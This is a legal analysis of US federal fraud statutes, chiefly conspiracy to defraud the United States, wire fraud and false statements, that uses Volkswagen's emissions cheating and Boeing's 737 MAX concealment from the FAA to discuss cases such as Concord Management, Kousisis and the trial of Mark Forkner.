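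Prosecutors must still prove that the conspirators were targeting the government, and they have lost cases on this point. In *Licciardi* (1994), the defendant sold cheap wine grapes as more expensive varieties, which would have led the buyer to file false reports with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. The Ninth Circuit reversed the conspiracy conviction because prosecutors had offered no evidence that he meant to obstruct the bureau. In *Mendez* (2008), a man used a fraudulent record to get a commercial driver's license from Florida. The federal Department of Transportation sets minimum standards for those licenses, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed because there was no evidence that he knew this. Volkswagen's supervisors could not have used this defense for what they told EPA, because the purpose of the deception was to obtain EPA's certificate. The lies to CARB would have been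 harder to charge on their own, because prosecutors would have had to show that the employees who lied were also trying to mislead the federal agency.

### Obstruction without deceit is not enough

Prosecutors must prove four elements: (1) an agreement (2) to obstruct a lawful function of the federal government (3) by deceitful or dishonest means, and (4) an overt act by at least one conspirator to carry it out. These elements come from *United States v. Caldwell*, a 1993 appeal about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, is based on them.

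The trial judge in *Caldwell* told jurors that they could convict if the defendants agreed to obstruct the IRS in collecting taxes, but did not tell them that the defendants must have planned to do it dishonestly. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It pointed out that if obstruction alone were enough, a husband who asked his wife to buy him a radar detector would be a felon, because they would be making it harder for the government to catch speeders.

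The requirement of deceit protects a good deal of corporate behavior that regulators dislike. A company can sue an agency, lobby against its rules or refuse a request that it has no duty to grant. Any of these may obstruct the agency's work, even intentionally, but none involves deceit. However, an agreement to deceive the agency about something it is responsible for finding out can be a criminal conspiracy even if neither its goal nor its method breaks any other law.

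### *Concord Management* and the duty to tell the truth

Regulated companies often have no clear legal duty to tell an agency everything it would like to know, which raises the question of whether a company can defraud the United States without breaking any disclosure rule. The fullest discussion is in *United States v. Concord Management and Consulting LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in November 2018.

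Concord was a Russian company accused of funding an operation in which Russians posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential election. The only count against it alleged a conspiracy to obstruct three agencies: the Federal Election Commission, which collects reports of election spending; the Justice Department, which registers foreign agents; and the State Department, which issues visas. Concord asked Judge Dabney Friedrich to dismiss the count, arguing that the indictment did not accuse it of breaking the election law or the foreign-agent law, and that concealing lawful conduct from the government could not be a crime.

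Friedrich refused, holding that the indictment did not have to allege a violation of any law other than § 371, because conspiracies to obstruct agencies by deceit "are illegal because § 371 makes them illegal". She relied on rulings from several appeals courts and on an earlier Washington case, *Kanchanalak*, in which the defendants had no obligation to report their identities to the election commission. The judge there let the charge stand. Prosecutors had accused the defendants of agreeing to use deceit to stop the commission from reporting accurately, not of failing to report.

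She then qualified the holding. The means must still be deceitful, and failing to disclose something is deceitful only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. The government conceded this at the hearing. Prosecutors who rely on silence alone must therefore identify the duty that the defendant breached, but that duty does not need to carry criminal penalties. Friedrich treated the alleged failures to report election spending as deceit, whether or not prosecutors could have charged them separately.

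So the result depends on what the conspirators agreed to do:

| What they agreed to do | Is it deceit under *Concord Management*? |
|---|---|
| Tell the agency something false | Yes, even if no rule required them to tell it anything |
| Stay silent when the law requires disclosure | Yes, even if the penalty for silence is only civil |
| Stay silent when the law does not require disclosure | No |

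Friedrich also noted that most of the deceit in the indictment, such as stolen identities and invented American activists, was directed at private people. Prosecutors had to connect it to a government function, which they had described as "administering federal requirements for disclosure". It is hard to see how anyone could obstruct the administration of a requirement that did not apply to them. She warned that the government might therefore have to prove at trial that the planned conduct would have required disclosure. The false visa applications did not raise this problem, because the applicants had lied in answer to direct questions. Prosecutors who describe the obstructed function carelessly may have to prove a legal duty that the statute itself does not require.

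Three of her other conclusions lower the burden on prosecutors. Prosecutors did not have to show that the lies were material, which the false-document felony in the Clean Air Act requires, or that Concord knew it was breaking the law. They did have to show that Concord knew which government function it was obstructing, but a general awareness that US agencies collect this kind of information would be enough.

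Courts disagree about the state of mind required. In *Curran* (1994), the Third Circuit required prosecutors to prove that a defendant who had disguised campaign donations knew his conduct was unlawful. Friedrich thought that court had confused the two clauses of § 371. The Ninth Circuit suggests telling jurors, where the evidence supports it, that someone who honestly misunderstands the law does not intend to defraud, even if the misunderstanding is irrational. Merely disagreeing with the law is no excuse. This defense could matter to a company whose lawyers sincerely but wrongly advised that a regulator was not entitled to certain information.

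*Concord Management* is a trial judge's ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that the allegations were true. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2020, shortly before trial, and no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning. Her holding that the charge requires no other violation is still well supported, because several appeals courts had already reached it. The rule about silence has weaker support, mainly a 1987 Ninth Circuit decision and the government's concession.

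A company that deals with an agency voluntarily may decline to answer its questions. But if it does answer, and its employees have agreed to lie so that the agency reaches the wrong conclusion, the company cannot argue in its defense that it could have said nothing. Half-truths are harder to classify as withholding or lying, and Friedrich did not have to decide how much a company must add to a statement that is accurate but misleading.

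### Is the clause too broad?

Critics have complained about conspiracy law for at least a century. In 1922, the legal scholar Francis Sayre called it "a veritable quicksand of shifting opinion and ill-considered thought" in an article that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The defraud clause is clearly open to this criticism because "dishonest" can cover many kinds of conduct and almost everything an agency does is a lawful function.

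Concord argued that the clause was unconstitutionally vague. Friedrich answered that the Supreme Court's definition had been public since 1924, and that the requirements of deceit and intent to obstruct protect people who act innocently. Other courts have rejected the same argument. In *Morosco* (2016), the conspirators found out in advance which public housing apartments in Massachusetts federal inspectors would visit, so that the housing authority could fix those up. The First Circuit held that the clause was not vague as applied to them. People who arrange for an inspector to see only the good apartments know that they are cheating, and so do engineers who write software to recognize an emissions test.

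A more serious objection is that judges, not Congress, created the crime. Federal courts are not supposed to invent crimes, yet defrauding the government of its "lawful function" appears nowhere in the statute. In *United States v. Coplan* (2012), people convicted over tax shelters sold by the accounting firm Ernst & Young argued to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, that the text covered only schemes to take the government's money or property. The court thought the argument had force and that the theory's origins justified skepticism. It still applied the broad definition, because the Supreme Court had adopted it and only the Supreme Court could abandon it. The Second Circuit overturned some of the convictions for lack of evidence.

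Congress has supported the broad reading more than this criticism implies. The 1867 act already forbade defrauding the United States "in any manner whatever". When Congress reissued the criminal code in 1948, it added the words "or any agency thereof" to reflect how courts had construed the statute, according to the official notes, which cite *Haas*. Congress therefore knew of the courts' interpretation and kept it. That does not make the original interpretation right, but it weakens the claim that the crime exists only because judges wanted it to.

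Another complaint is that prosecutors can use the defraud clause to get around the limits of more specific crimes. In *Minarik* (1989) the Sixth Circuit reversed a conviction because prosecutors' use of the clause had caused "great confusion" about what the defendant was accused of doing. Later courts confined that ruling, and most allow prosecutors to invoke both clauses, as they did against Volkswagen. The complaint still has some merit, because if Friedrich is right about materiality and knowledge of the law, an agreement to make a false statement can be easier to prosecute than the statement itself.

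The largest uncertainty is whether the Supreme Court will narrow § 371. It has repeatedly narrowed the wire and mail fraud statutes, which it now confines to schemes aimed at money or property. Section 371 also uses the word "defraud", and Concord's lawyers formally preserved the argument that the court should overrule *Hammerschmidt* and limit the clause in the same way. They could have quoted Taft, who wrote in that case that the word usually means "wronging one in his property rights by dishonest methods or schemes". The court relied on that sentence in *McNally* (1987), when it first confined mail fraud to property.

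But *McNally* is also the best evidence against extending the rule. The court decided it two days after *Tanner*, which had just repeated the broad definition for conspiracies against the United States. The justices explained in *McNally* that the two statutes differ because § 371 protects the federal government, while Congress wrote the mail fraud statute to protect people's property. The difference has survived so far. The Ninth Circuit revised its instruction in March 2024, and the commentary still states that a conspiracy under the defraud clause need not aim to take property, while wire fraud must. On that basis the clause looks safe for cases like Volkswagen's, in which employees lied directly to an agency about something it had to decide. If the Supreme Court does narrow the clause, it seems most likely to start with "dishonest" conduct that involves no false statement and no breach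 of duty.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Prosecutors charged Boeing only with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with wire fraud or a false-document offense. Boeing admitted the facts in 2021 and again in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

Before a US airline can fly a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether it is airworthy and how much extra training pilots will need. Separate FAA groups make these decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group sets the training requirement by comparing the new plane with the previous version and assigning a level from A to E. Pilots could complete Level B training on a tablet in a few hours, but Level D required time in a full-flight simulator, which could cost an airline millions of dollars. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX rated no higher than Level B so that airlines already flying the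 older 737 could adopt it cheaply.

The MAX had larger engines, which made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could switch on only in that unusual maneuver. Boeing later expanded MCAS to work across nearly the whole speed range, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA officials assessing airworthiness about the expansion, but not the ones deciding on training, who provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

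Three months later, one of Boeing's technical pilots noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague. The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. He was right up to that point, but the conspiracy that Boeing admitted began then, because the two pilots now knew that the FAA group was relying on outdated information and did not correct it. A week later, Boeing asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying that the system operated "outside normal operating envelope". One of the pilots repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required only Level B training. Neither the report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

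All four elements are easy to find here. The two pilots agreed to conceal the change, they did so to influence the FAA group's decision on training, they gave the group a reason they knew was no longer true, and the emails were overt acts. The requests to delete MCAS are important because they went beyond silence. The admitted facts say the pilots understood that they were responsible for updating the FAA group, but do not name a regulation that required it. If the pilots had simply kept quiet, Boeing could have asked which legal duty they had breached, as *Concord Management* would allow.

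Some FAA officials knew about the expanded software, so Boeing could have answered a charge of deceiving "the FAA" by saying that the agency already knew. Prosecutors therefore named the Aircraft Evaluation Group and its specific function in the charge. They did not have to prove that the FAA lost money, that airlines overpaid or that the deception caused the crashes.

### How the Boeing case ended without a conviction

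The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a running record of the case, begins on January 7, 2021, when prosecutors filed the conspiracy charge together with a deferred prosecution agreement. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing made the required payments and ran an effective program to prevent fraud.

The department had not consulted the families of the dead because it did not believe that they were victims of the crime. Formally, the only victim was a government function. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, ruled that the relatives who had come to court were victims because the conspiracy had directly harmed them. The ruling gave them the right to be consulted and heard, but not control over the case.

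In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud program to its factories, where workers had, for example, falsely stamped work records as complete. Those records supported Boeing's certifications to the FAA that each plane was airworthy. The department did not accuse Boeing of a new conspiracy to deceive the FAA.

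In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. Instead of going to trial, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025 and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
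| Crash victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing further |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programs | No set amount | At least $455 million |

The two penalties add up to $487.2 million, twice the $243.6 million that Boeing admitted saving through the deception. The Fifth Circuit later described the 2025 agreement as imposing $1.1 billion in fines, but less than a quarter of that was a new fine. The largest item was money Boeing agreed to spend internally, and its spending since July 2024 counted towards that amount.

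O'Connor granted the dismissal in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, on November 6, 2025, though he made clear he thought it was a mistake. The government had once insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not reform itself, but now it would let Boeing choose its own consultant. He called the Justice Department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The department had pointed to a jury's acquittal of one of the technical pilots, but O'Connor answered that the pilot had argued he was a scapegoat for the company.

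He dismissed the case anyway because he had little legal basis to refuse. Federal prosecutors need a judge's approval to drop a case, but under Fifth Circuit precedent the judge can refuse only if they act in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or give no real reasons. He could not substitute his own view of the public interest for theirs. The families were divided, with some supporting the agreement and others wanting a trial.

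The families who objected asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, and it refused on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so any challenge to it was moot. The judges also found that the department had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the law on victims' rights gave them no power to review the merits of a dismissal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the same court had rejected their challenge to the 2021 agreement as too early in 2023 and was now rejecting it as too late. He has a point about the 2021 agreement. O'Connor had found that the department broke the law by negotiating it without the families, but he held in February 2023 that he had no authority to review or change its terms.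 The Fifth Circuit never decided whether a court could set such an agreement aside altogether. It refused to rehear the case on May 22, 2026, and its decision took effect on June 18.

None of these rulings was about the meaning of "defraud". Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts, but it never had to contest the charge before a jury. It has no conviction, while Volkswagen, which also deceived a federal agency about software, has three, because prosecutors chose to accept different outcomes in the two cases. Boeing's 2025 agreement lasts two years from the time it signed the agreement or hired its consultant, whichever came later. If the department decides, in its "sole discretion", that Boeing has broken the agreement, prosecutors can bring the same charge again.

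## Wire fraud and the need for a victim who loses money or property

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for a conspiracy under § 371. But it is harder to use against a company that cheats a regulator, because the statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, covers only schemes to obtain money or property. A regulator that grants an approval because of a lie has usually lost neither. In the wire fraud part of the Volkswagen case, prosecutors therefore treated the people who bought the cars as the victims. They later took a similar approach with the airlines that bought the Boeing 737 MAX, and lost at trial.

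### What prosecutors must prove

The leading modern decision on the wire fraud statute, the Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), concerned a painting contractor and divides the offense into three parts. The defendant must devise or intend to devise a scheme, the scheme must aim to obtain money or property, and the means must be false or fraudulent pretenses, representations or promises. Someone must also send an interstate or foreign electronic communication to carry out the scheme. This requirement is rarely difficult to meet because internet communications count, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) notes. Prosecutors can charge each transmission separately, so four counts carry up to 80 years in prison.

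The false statement must be material, and the defendant must intend to defraud. In the Ninth Circuit, that means an intent to "deceive and cheat", although someone who takes money by deception is still guilty even if they plan to pay it back. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the scheme succeeded or that any particular victim relied on the lie, so in a case like Volkswagen's they would not need to show which buyers had seen which advertisement.

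Half-truths are easier to classify under the wire fraud statute than under the defraud clause. In *USA v. Jesenik* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of three executives of Aequitas Management, a collapsed investment firm. It approved an instruction telling jurors that a statement can be false if it is partly true but misleading because of what the speaker leaves out. Under that instruction, a carmaker could be guilty if it truthfully advertised its result on EPA's treadmill without mentioning that the car detected when it was on the treadmill.

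### A regulator's decision is not property

The property requirement dates from the Supreme Court's mail fraud decision in *McNally* (1987). Courts read the mail and wire fraud statutes alike because their wording is the same. Congress responded to *McNally* by extending the statutes to schemes to deprive someone of "honest services", but the Supreme Court has since limited that extension to bribes and kickbacks. Nobody accused Volkswagen's engineers of bribing EPA.

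The closest match to a certificate of conformity is the license in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000). Louisiana allowed only owners it considered suitable to run video poker machines. Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer, helped a client obtain a license in the names of the client's children, which hid the two men's stake and their financial problems. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the mail fraud convictions. It held that choosing who may run video poker is an exercise of the state's power to regulate, and that a license is not property while the state still holds it. Prosecutors had pointed to the fees and share of revenue that Louisiana collected from the machines, but nobody had cheated the state of that money. Similarly, a carmaker that lies in its application but pays the application fee has not cheated the government of money.

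A deceived agency loses at least some of its employees' time, and prosecutors relied on that kind of loss in *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Allies of Chris Christie, then the governor of New Jersey, wanted to punish the mayor of Fort Lee for refusing to endorse him. In September 2013 they cut the town's reserved lanes onto the George Washington Bridge from three to one and pretended it was for a traffic study. The agency that ran the bridge paid for extra toll collectors and for engineers to gather useless data. The Supreme Court agreed that an agency's money and its employees' labor are property, but it again reversed unanimously, because Christie's allies had wanted a traffic jam and the wages were only an "incidental byproduct". Volkswagen's false explanations in 2014 and 2015 also wasted the time of CARB's engineers, but that was not the purpose of the lies.

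For decades, prosecutors in New York could avoid these difficulties. The Second Circuit treated the "right to control" one's own assets as property, so withholding information that mattered to someone's financial decision could be fraud. Louis Ciminelli, a Buffalo developer, worked with a board member of a nonprofit to tailor its requests for proposals to his own company, which won a $750 million project. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory because information useful for making a decision is not a traditional form of property. It worried that the theory could make almost any deceptive act a crime. After *Ciminelli*, prosecutors cannot argue that EPA had a property right to accurate information about Volkswagen's engines.

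The Second Circuit applied the same limit to an agency's confidential information in its second decision in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). David Blaszczak, a consultant to hedge funds, obtained confidential information from the federal agency that runs Medicare about what it planned to pay for certain treatments, and the funds traded on it. The Second Circuit upheld his convictions in 2019. After *Kelly*, the Supreme Court sent the case back, and the Justice Department conceded that the information was not the agency's property. The appeals court agreed, two to one, reasoning that plans for a future regulation are part of regulating. The ruling suggests that a company that obtained a regulator's secret inspection schedule in order to pass the inspection would not be guilty of wire fraud either. It might well be guilty under the defraud clause, like the conspirators in *Morosco*, who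 learned in advance which apartments federal inspectors would visit.

In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a private company's confidential information can be property, in a case about a Wall Street Journal reporter who leaked articles before publication. But in July 2025 the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who traded on confidential information from his job. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the trial judge wrongly let jurors convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. The decision came two months after *Kousisis*, so the Supreme Court's latest ruling has not stopped appeals courts from enforcing the property requirement strictly.

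### Volkswagen's buyers as the victims

Prosecutors avoided all of these problems by charging Volkswagen with conspiring to take its customers' money. The lies to EPA still mattered as a means of making the sales, because the company could not legally sell the cars without certificates. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court treated this as the usual pattern when a company lies about complying with a rule in order to get paid, with the damage to the regulator being a byproduct.

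Volkswagen also deceived buyers directly with its "clean diesel" advertising. In a civil complaint filed in March 2016, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of advertising the cars as low-emission, environmentally friendly, compliant with emissions standards and likely to hold their resale value. The agency put the cars' average price at about $28,000.

Volkswagen's best defense would have been that the buyers got a good car. The diesels ran well and used little fuel, and weakening the emission controls helped make them attractive. This argument had some legal support when the company signed its plea agreement in January 2017. Four federal appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit, which covers Detroit, had rejected fraud convictions where the defendant did not mean to cause the victim an economic loss. In *United States v. Sadler* (2014), the Sixth Circuit reversed the wire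 fraud conviction of a woman who had lied to drug distributors about why she was buying painkillers. The distributors had received their full price, so she had not cheated them of property.

Volkswagen would have had trouble defending itself even under *Sadler*. The distributors in that case received the money they were promised, whereas Volkswagen's customers received cars that did not match their description. A defense lawyer could still have argued that the difference did not lower the cars' value, and an appeals court might have taken that argument seriously.

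*Kousisis* ruled out that argument. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting and Construction, which won work restoring a bridge and a railroad station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transportation department required bidders to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, a small firm owned mostly by people who count as socially and economically disadvantaged under federal rules. Alpha promised to buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from such a firm, Markias. Markias only passed invoices and checks between Alpha and the actual suppliers, and kept about $170,000 for doing so. The state was satisfied with the painting, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

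All nine justices voted to uphold the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the court that a person "obtains" money even when he gives something of equal value in return. The wire fraud statute does not mention economic loss, but Kousisis argued that such a loss was part of the ordinary legal meaning of "fraud" when Congress used the word. Barrett answered that older cases did not consistently require it. A victim who sued for damages had to prove a financial loss, but one who wanted to cancel the contract generally did not, and neither did a prosecutor who charged the crime of false pretenses. In an 1840 Maine case, a man traded away a horse by falsely claiming it was one called "the Charley". The court upheld the guilty verdict even though he insisted that his horse was just as good.

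Lawyers call this theory fraudulent inducement, because the victim's injury is being tricked into the transaction. The theory suits emissions cases particularly well, because a buyer may pay for low emissions to protect other people's lungs, and a hidden defeat device thwarts that aim even if the resale value doesn't change. According to Law360's *High court ruling bucks trend of narrowing fraud theories* (2025), the government warned the court that requiring an economic loss would leave out charity fraud and any other fraud that exploits a victim's "idiosyncratic preferences".

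Fraudulent inducement is hard to distinguish from the theory that failed in *Ciminelli*, because both involve a defendant who hides something from a person deciding how to spend money. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the outcome may depend on how prosecutors frame the charge and how the judge instructs the jury, rather than on the facts. A charge that buyers lost accurate information about their cars fails, but a charge that the lie induced them to hand over $28,000 meets the property requirement.

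### How important must the lie be?

Without a requirement of economic loss, materiality is the main thing that separates wire fraud from ordinary dishonesty in business. The Supreme Court left its meaning open in *Kousisis* because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material. There are two main candidates:

- **The reasonable-person test.** A lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the defendant knew or should have known that this particular victim would probably think it important.
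- **The essence-of-the-bargain test.** A lie is material only if it concerns something central to the deal.

Oddly, the defendants wanted the looser test, while the government wanted the stricter one to reassure the court that it would not prosecute trivial lies. Richard Cooke, writing for the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, expected the government to find it hard to retreat from that position in later cases.

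Justice Clarence Thomas and Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied the stricter test to the same facts and disagreed about the result. Thomas doubted that the lie was material. He wrote that the contracts were for repairing bridges and that the hiring requirement made no difference to the quality of the repairs. Under the contracts, Alpha would lose pay for late or unsatisfactory work, but breaking the hiring requirement only allowed the state to terminate the contracts. He also thought that if the government knew such fraud was widespread and kept paying, that would suggest it did not really care about the fraud.

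Sotomayor thought the lie was plainly material. The hiring requirement was the only one of 17 warranties in the signed documents whose breach the contract expressly called material. The state had devoted a whole phase of the bidding to it and could not have carried out the projects as funded without it, because the federal grants depended on compliance. Kousisis had also gone to great trouble to hide what he was doing, which would have made little sense if the requirement didn't matter to anyone.

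Her reasoning would make Volkswagen's lie material under either test. The company could not lawfully have sold the cars without valid certificates, much as Pennsylvania could not have used the federal money without the hiring requirement. Volkswagen also marketed the engines under a name that included the word "Clean". Under Thomas's approach, the company could answer that people buy cars for transport, and that excess nitrogen oxides do not make a car slower or less comfortable. That answer seems weak for a product advertised on its low emissions, but it would be much stronger for a carmaker that hid the same software and never mentioned emissions to its customers.

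Thomas also suggested that lies about the hiring requirement might be immaterial. If the requirement was unconstitutional, as he suspected, a reasonable person might attach no importance to it. Under *Dennis*, a defendant charged with conspiring to defraud the United States cannot excuse a lie by attacking the rule it was meant to evade. Thomas did not question that principle, but his suggestion could matter to regulated companies because it would let a wire fraud defendant make the same attack when disputing materiality.

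Justice Neil Gorsuch was more worried about victims who get everything they were promised. He imagined a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, is hired, and does excellent work. He read a footnote in the majority opinion to mean that she could be guilty of wire fraud, because the parents paid her after a material lie. He would require prosecutors to show that the defendant meant to deny the victim the benefit of the bargain. Sotomayor also thought the court should have left such cases for a later decision. Neither objection would have helped Volkswagen, because its buyers did not get the cars they were promised. Gorsuch agreed that Kousisis was guilty even under the rule he proposed.

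Appeals courts have only begun to address these questions. The Ninth Circuit's *Jesenik* ruling also approved the trial judge's instruction on materiality. In May 2026 the former chief executive of Aequitas asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The *Jesenik Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) objects to what it calls a "bright-line rule" in the Ninth Circuit that stops defendants from using investors' behavior to show that a false statement did not matter to those investors. A carmaker would want to use the same kind of evidence, such as surveys showing that its customers cared about mileage and not emissions.

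A trial judge in Texas has set a different kind of limit on wire fraud charges. On May 6, 2026, Judge Karen Gren Scholer dismissed 13 wire fraud counts against four people accused of running a $1 billion tax shelter scheme. According to the law firm Benesch, she held that prosecutors had violated due process by charging wire fraud for conduct that belonged under the criminal tax statutes, which require proof that the defendant acted willfully. Benesch expects defendants in other fields with their own criminal provisions to make the same argument. It would be harder to make in vehicle emissions cases, because the Clean Air Act's false-document felony requires only that the defendant acted knowingly, so prosecutors who charge wire fraud instead have to prove more.

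### The trial of Mark Forkner

The most direct courtroom test of this theory came in 2022, in the case of Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who wrote the message about having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing had settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, but a grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on different charges: two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud (Department of Justice, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*).

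The wire fraud counts named Boeing's US airline customers as the victims. Prosecutors alleged that Forkner hid the expansion of MCAS, the plane's nose-down software, from the FAA's training group, and that the airlines therefore paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars for the planes without knowing something important about them. The price of a plane depended on the training decision. CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that a simulator training requirement could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, the discount it had promised Southwest Airlines if the airline's pilots needed simulators.

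Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the two aircraft-parts counts in February 2022, ruling that MCAS, which is flight-control software, was not a part under the statute. Congress had passed the statute in 2000 to deal with counterfeit and defective parts. O'Connor let the four wire fraud counts go to trial in Fort Worth.

Forkner's lawyers argued that he had not known about the change to MCAS. In their slides for a legal conference, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (Gerger Hennessy Martin, 2022), they summarized the dispute as whether he had learned of it, and added that the FAA itself had known. In 2019, his lawyer had explained the message by saying that the simulator was not working properly when Forkner wrote it. Boeing had admitted in its settlement that he understood the change, but he was not a party to that settlement and its admissions did not bind him.

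On March 23, 2022, the fourth day of the trial, the jury acquitted him on all four counts. It had deliberated for less than two hours according to CBS News, and for less than one according to Courthouse News.

Jurors do not give reasons, but the speed of the verdict and the focus of the defense suggest that the prosecution lost on the evidence. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* also concluded that the jury apparently accepted that Boeing's engineers never told Forkner about the change. If he did not know, he had no intent to defraud anyone, and it made no difference whether the supposed victim was the FAA or an airline. Some jurors may also have been reluctant to hold one pilot responsible for a failure involving many people at Boeing.

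The verdict is therefore little guide to whether airlines can be the victims of a lie told to the FAA. O'Connor had allowed the jury to consider that theory, and because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, no higher court reviewed it. The trial also came before *Ciminelli* and *Kousisis*. Today, prosecutors would have to be careful with the claim that the airlines lacked important information when they paid, because it resembles the "right to control" theory. They could instead argue that the deception induced the airlines to buy the planes or pay more for them.

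They would still have to connect a lie told to one party with money lost by another. Volkswagen advertised to its buyers, so it deceived the same people whose money it took. Forkner was accused mainly of deceiving the FAA. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses the money:

- **Ninth Circuit.** In *United States v. Lew* (1989), it reversed the mail fraud convictions of an immigration lawyer who had lied to the Labor Department on behalf of paying clients. Prosecutors had to show that he meant to get money from whomever he deceived.
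- **Eighth Circuit.** In *United States v. Blumeyer* (1997), a case about a Missouri insurance company, it held that someone who lies to a regulator to stop it from interfering with a scheme to take other people's money is guilty of fraud. The Fifth Circuit, whose law governed Forkner's trial, took a similar view in 2010.

A Philadelphia case shows that juries will convict on such facts when there is strong evidence that the defendant knew of the deception. Moshe Porat, the dean of Temple University's business school, arranged for inflated data to be sent to U.S. News & World Report, which then ranked the school's online MBA first in the country. The school claimed, for example, that every new student had submitted admissions test scores, when only about a fifth had. The magazine lost no money, but students paid tuition to attend a top-ranked program. The Third Circuit upheld Porat's conviction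 in 2023, even though the students had received the education they paid for.

### One lie, charged two ways

Suppose a carmaker's employee emails EPA to say that a new diesel has no device that weakens its emission controls, knowing this is false. EPA issues the certificate. The company sells 1,000 cars at $30,000 each and advertises them as meeting federal emissions standards. Prosecutors could try to charge the email as wire fraud in two ways.

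| | EPA as the victim | Buyers as the victims |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wanted from the victim | A certificate | $30 million |
| Is it money or property? | No (*Cleveland*) | Yes |
| The email's role | The whole deception | One step toward selling the cars |
| Possible fallback | Wasted staff time, which fails under *Kelly* | None needed |
| "The cars were worth the price" | Irrelevant | No defense (*Kousisis*) |
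| Who must have cared about the lie | Irrelevant, since the charge has already failed | Buyers, to a degree the Supreme Court has not settled |
| Likely result | Dismissal | Trial |

The advertising makes the second charge much stronger, because it repeats the lie to buyers. Without it, prosecutors in California or elsewhere in the Ninth Circuit would have to show that the company meant to deceive buyers through the certificate or the engine label. The second charge could still go ahead if EPA discovered the lie before the company sold any cars, because the statute punishes a scheme to defraud even if it fails. The employee's lie to EPA might also support a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, but only if he had agreed with someone else to tell it.

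## False statements, false import papers and destroyed records

An engineer who lies to EPA on his own to hide a mistake has probably committed a felony under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, even though he joined no conspiracy and cheated nobody of money. Separate statutes punish lying to get goods through customs and destroying evidence. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to both of those offenses, but prosecutors never charged it under § 1001.

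### The general false-statement statute

*18 U.S. Code § 1001* sets out three forms of the false-statement offense, each with a maximum of five years in prison in an ordinary case.

| Form | What it forbids | How a carmaker might commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment, (a)(1) | Hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" | Arranging a demonstration so that EPA staff do not notice a device that the company had to disclose |
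| False statement, (a)(2) | Making a materially false statement, spoken or written | Telling EPA staff in a meeting that a car meets the nitrogen oxide standard |
| False document, (a)(3) | Making or using a document known to contain a materially false entry | Submitting an altered test report |

For each form, prosecutors must show that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully" and that the matter fell within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government. They do not have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost anything because of it. The statute exempts statements and documents that parties to a court case or their lawyers submit to the judge.

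The word "willfully" makes the offense harder to prove. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that it requires a defendant to have known that making the false statement was unlawful. Even so, someone who lies to a federal official about a safety test will rarely persuade a jury that he thought this was legal. The Clean Air Act's false-document felony generally requires only that the defendant acted knowingly.

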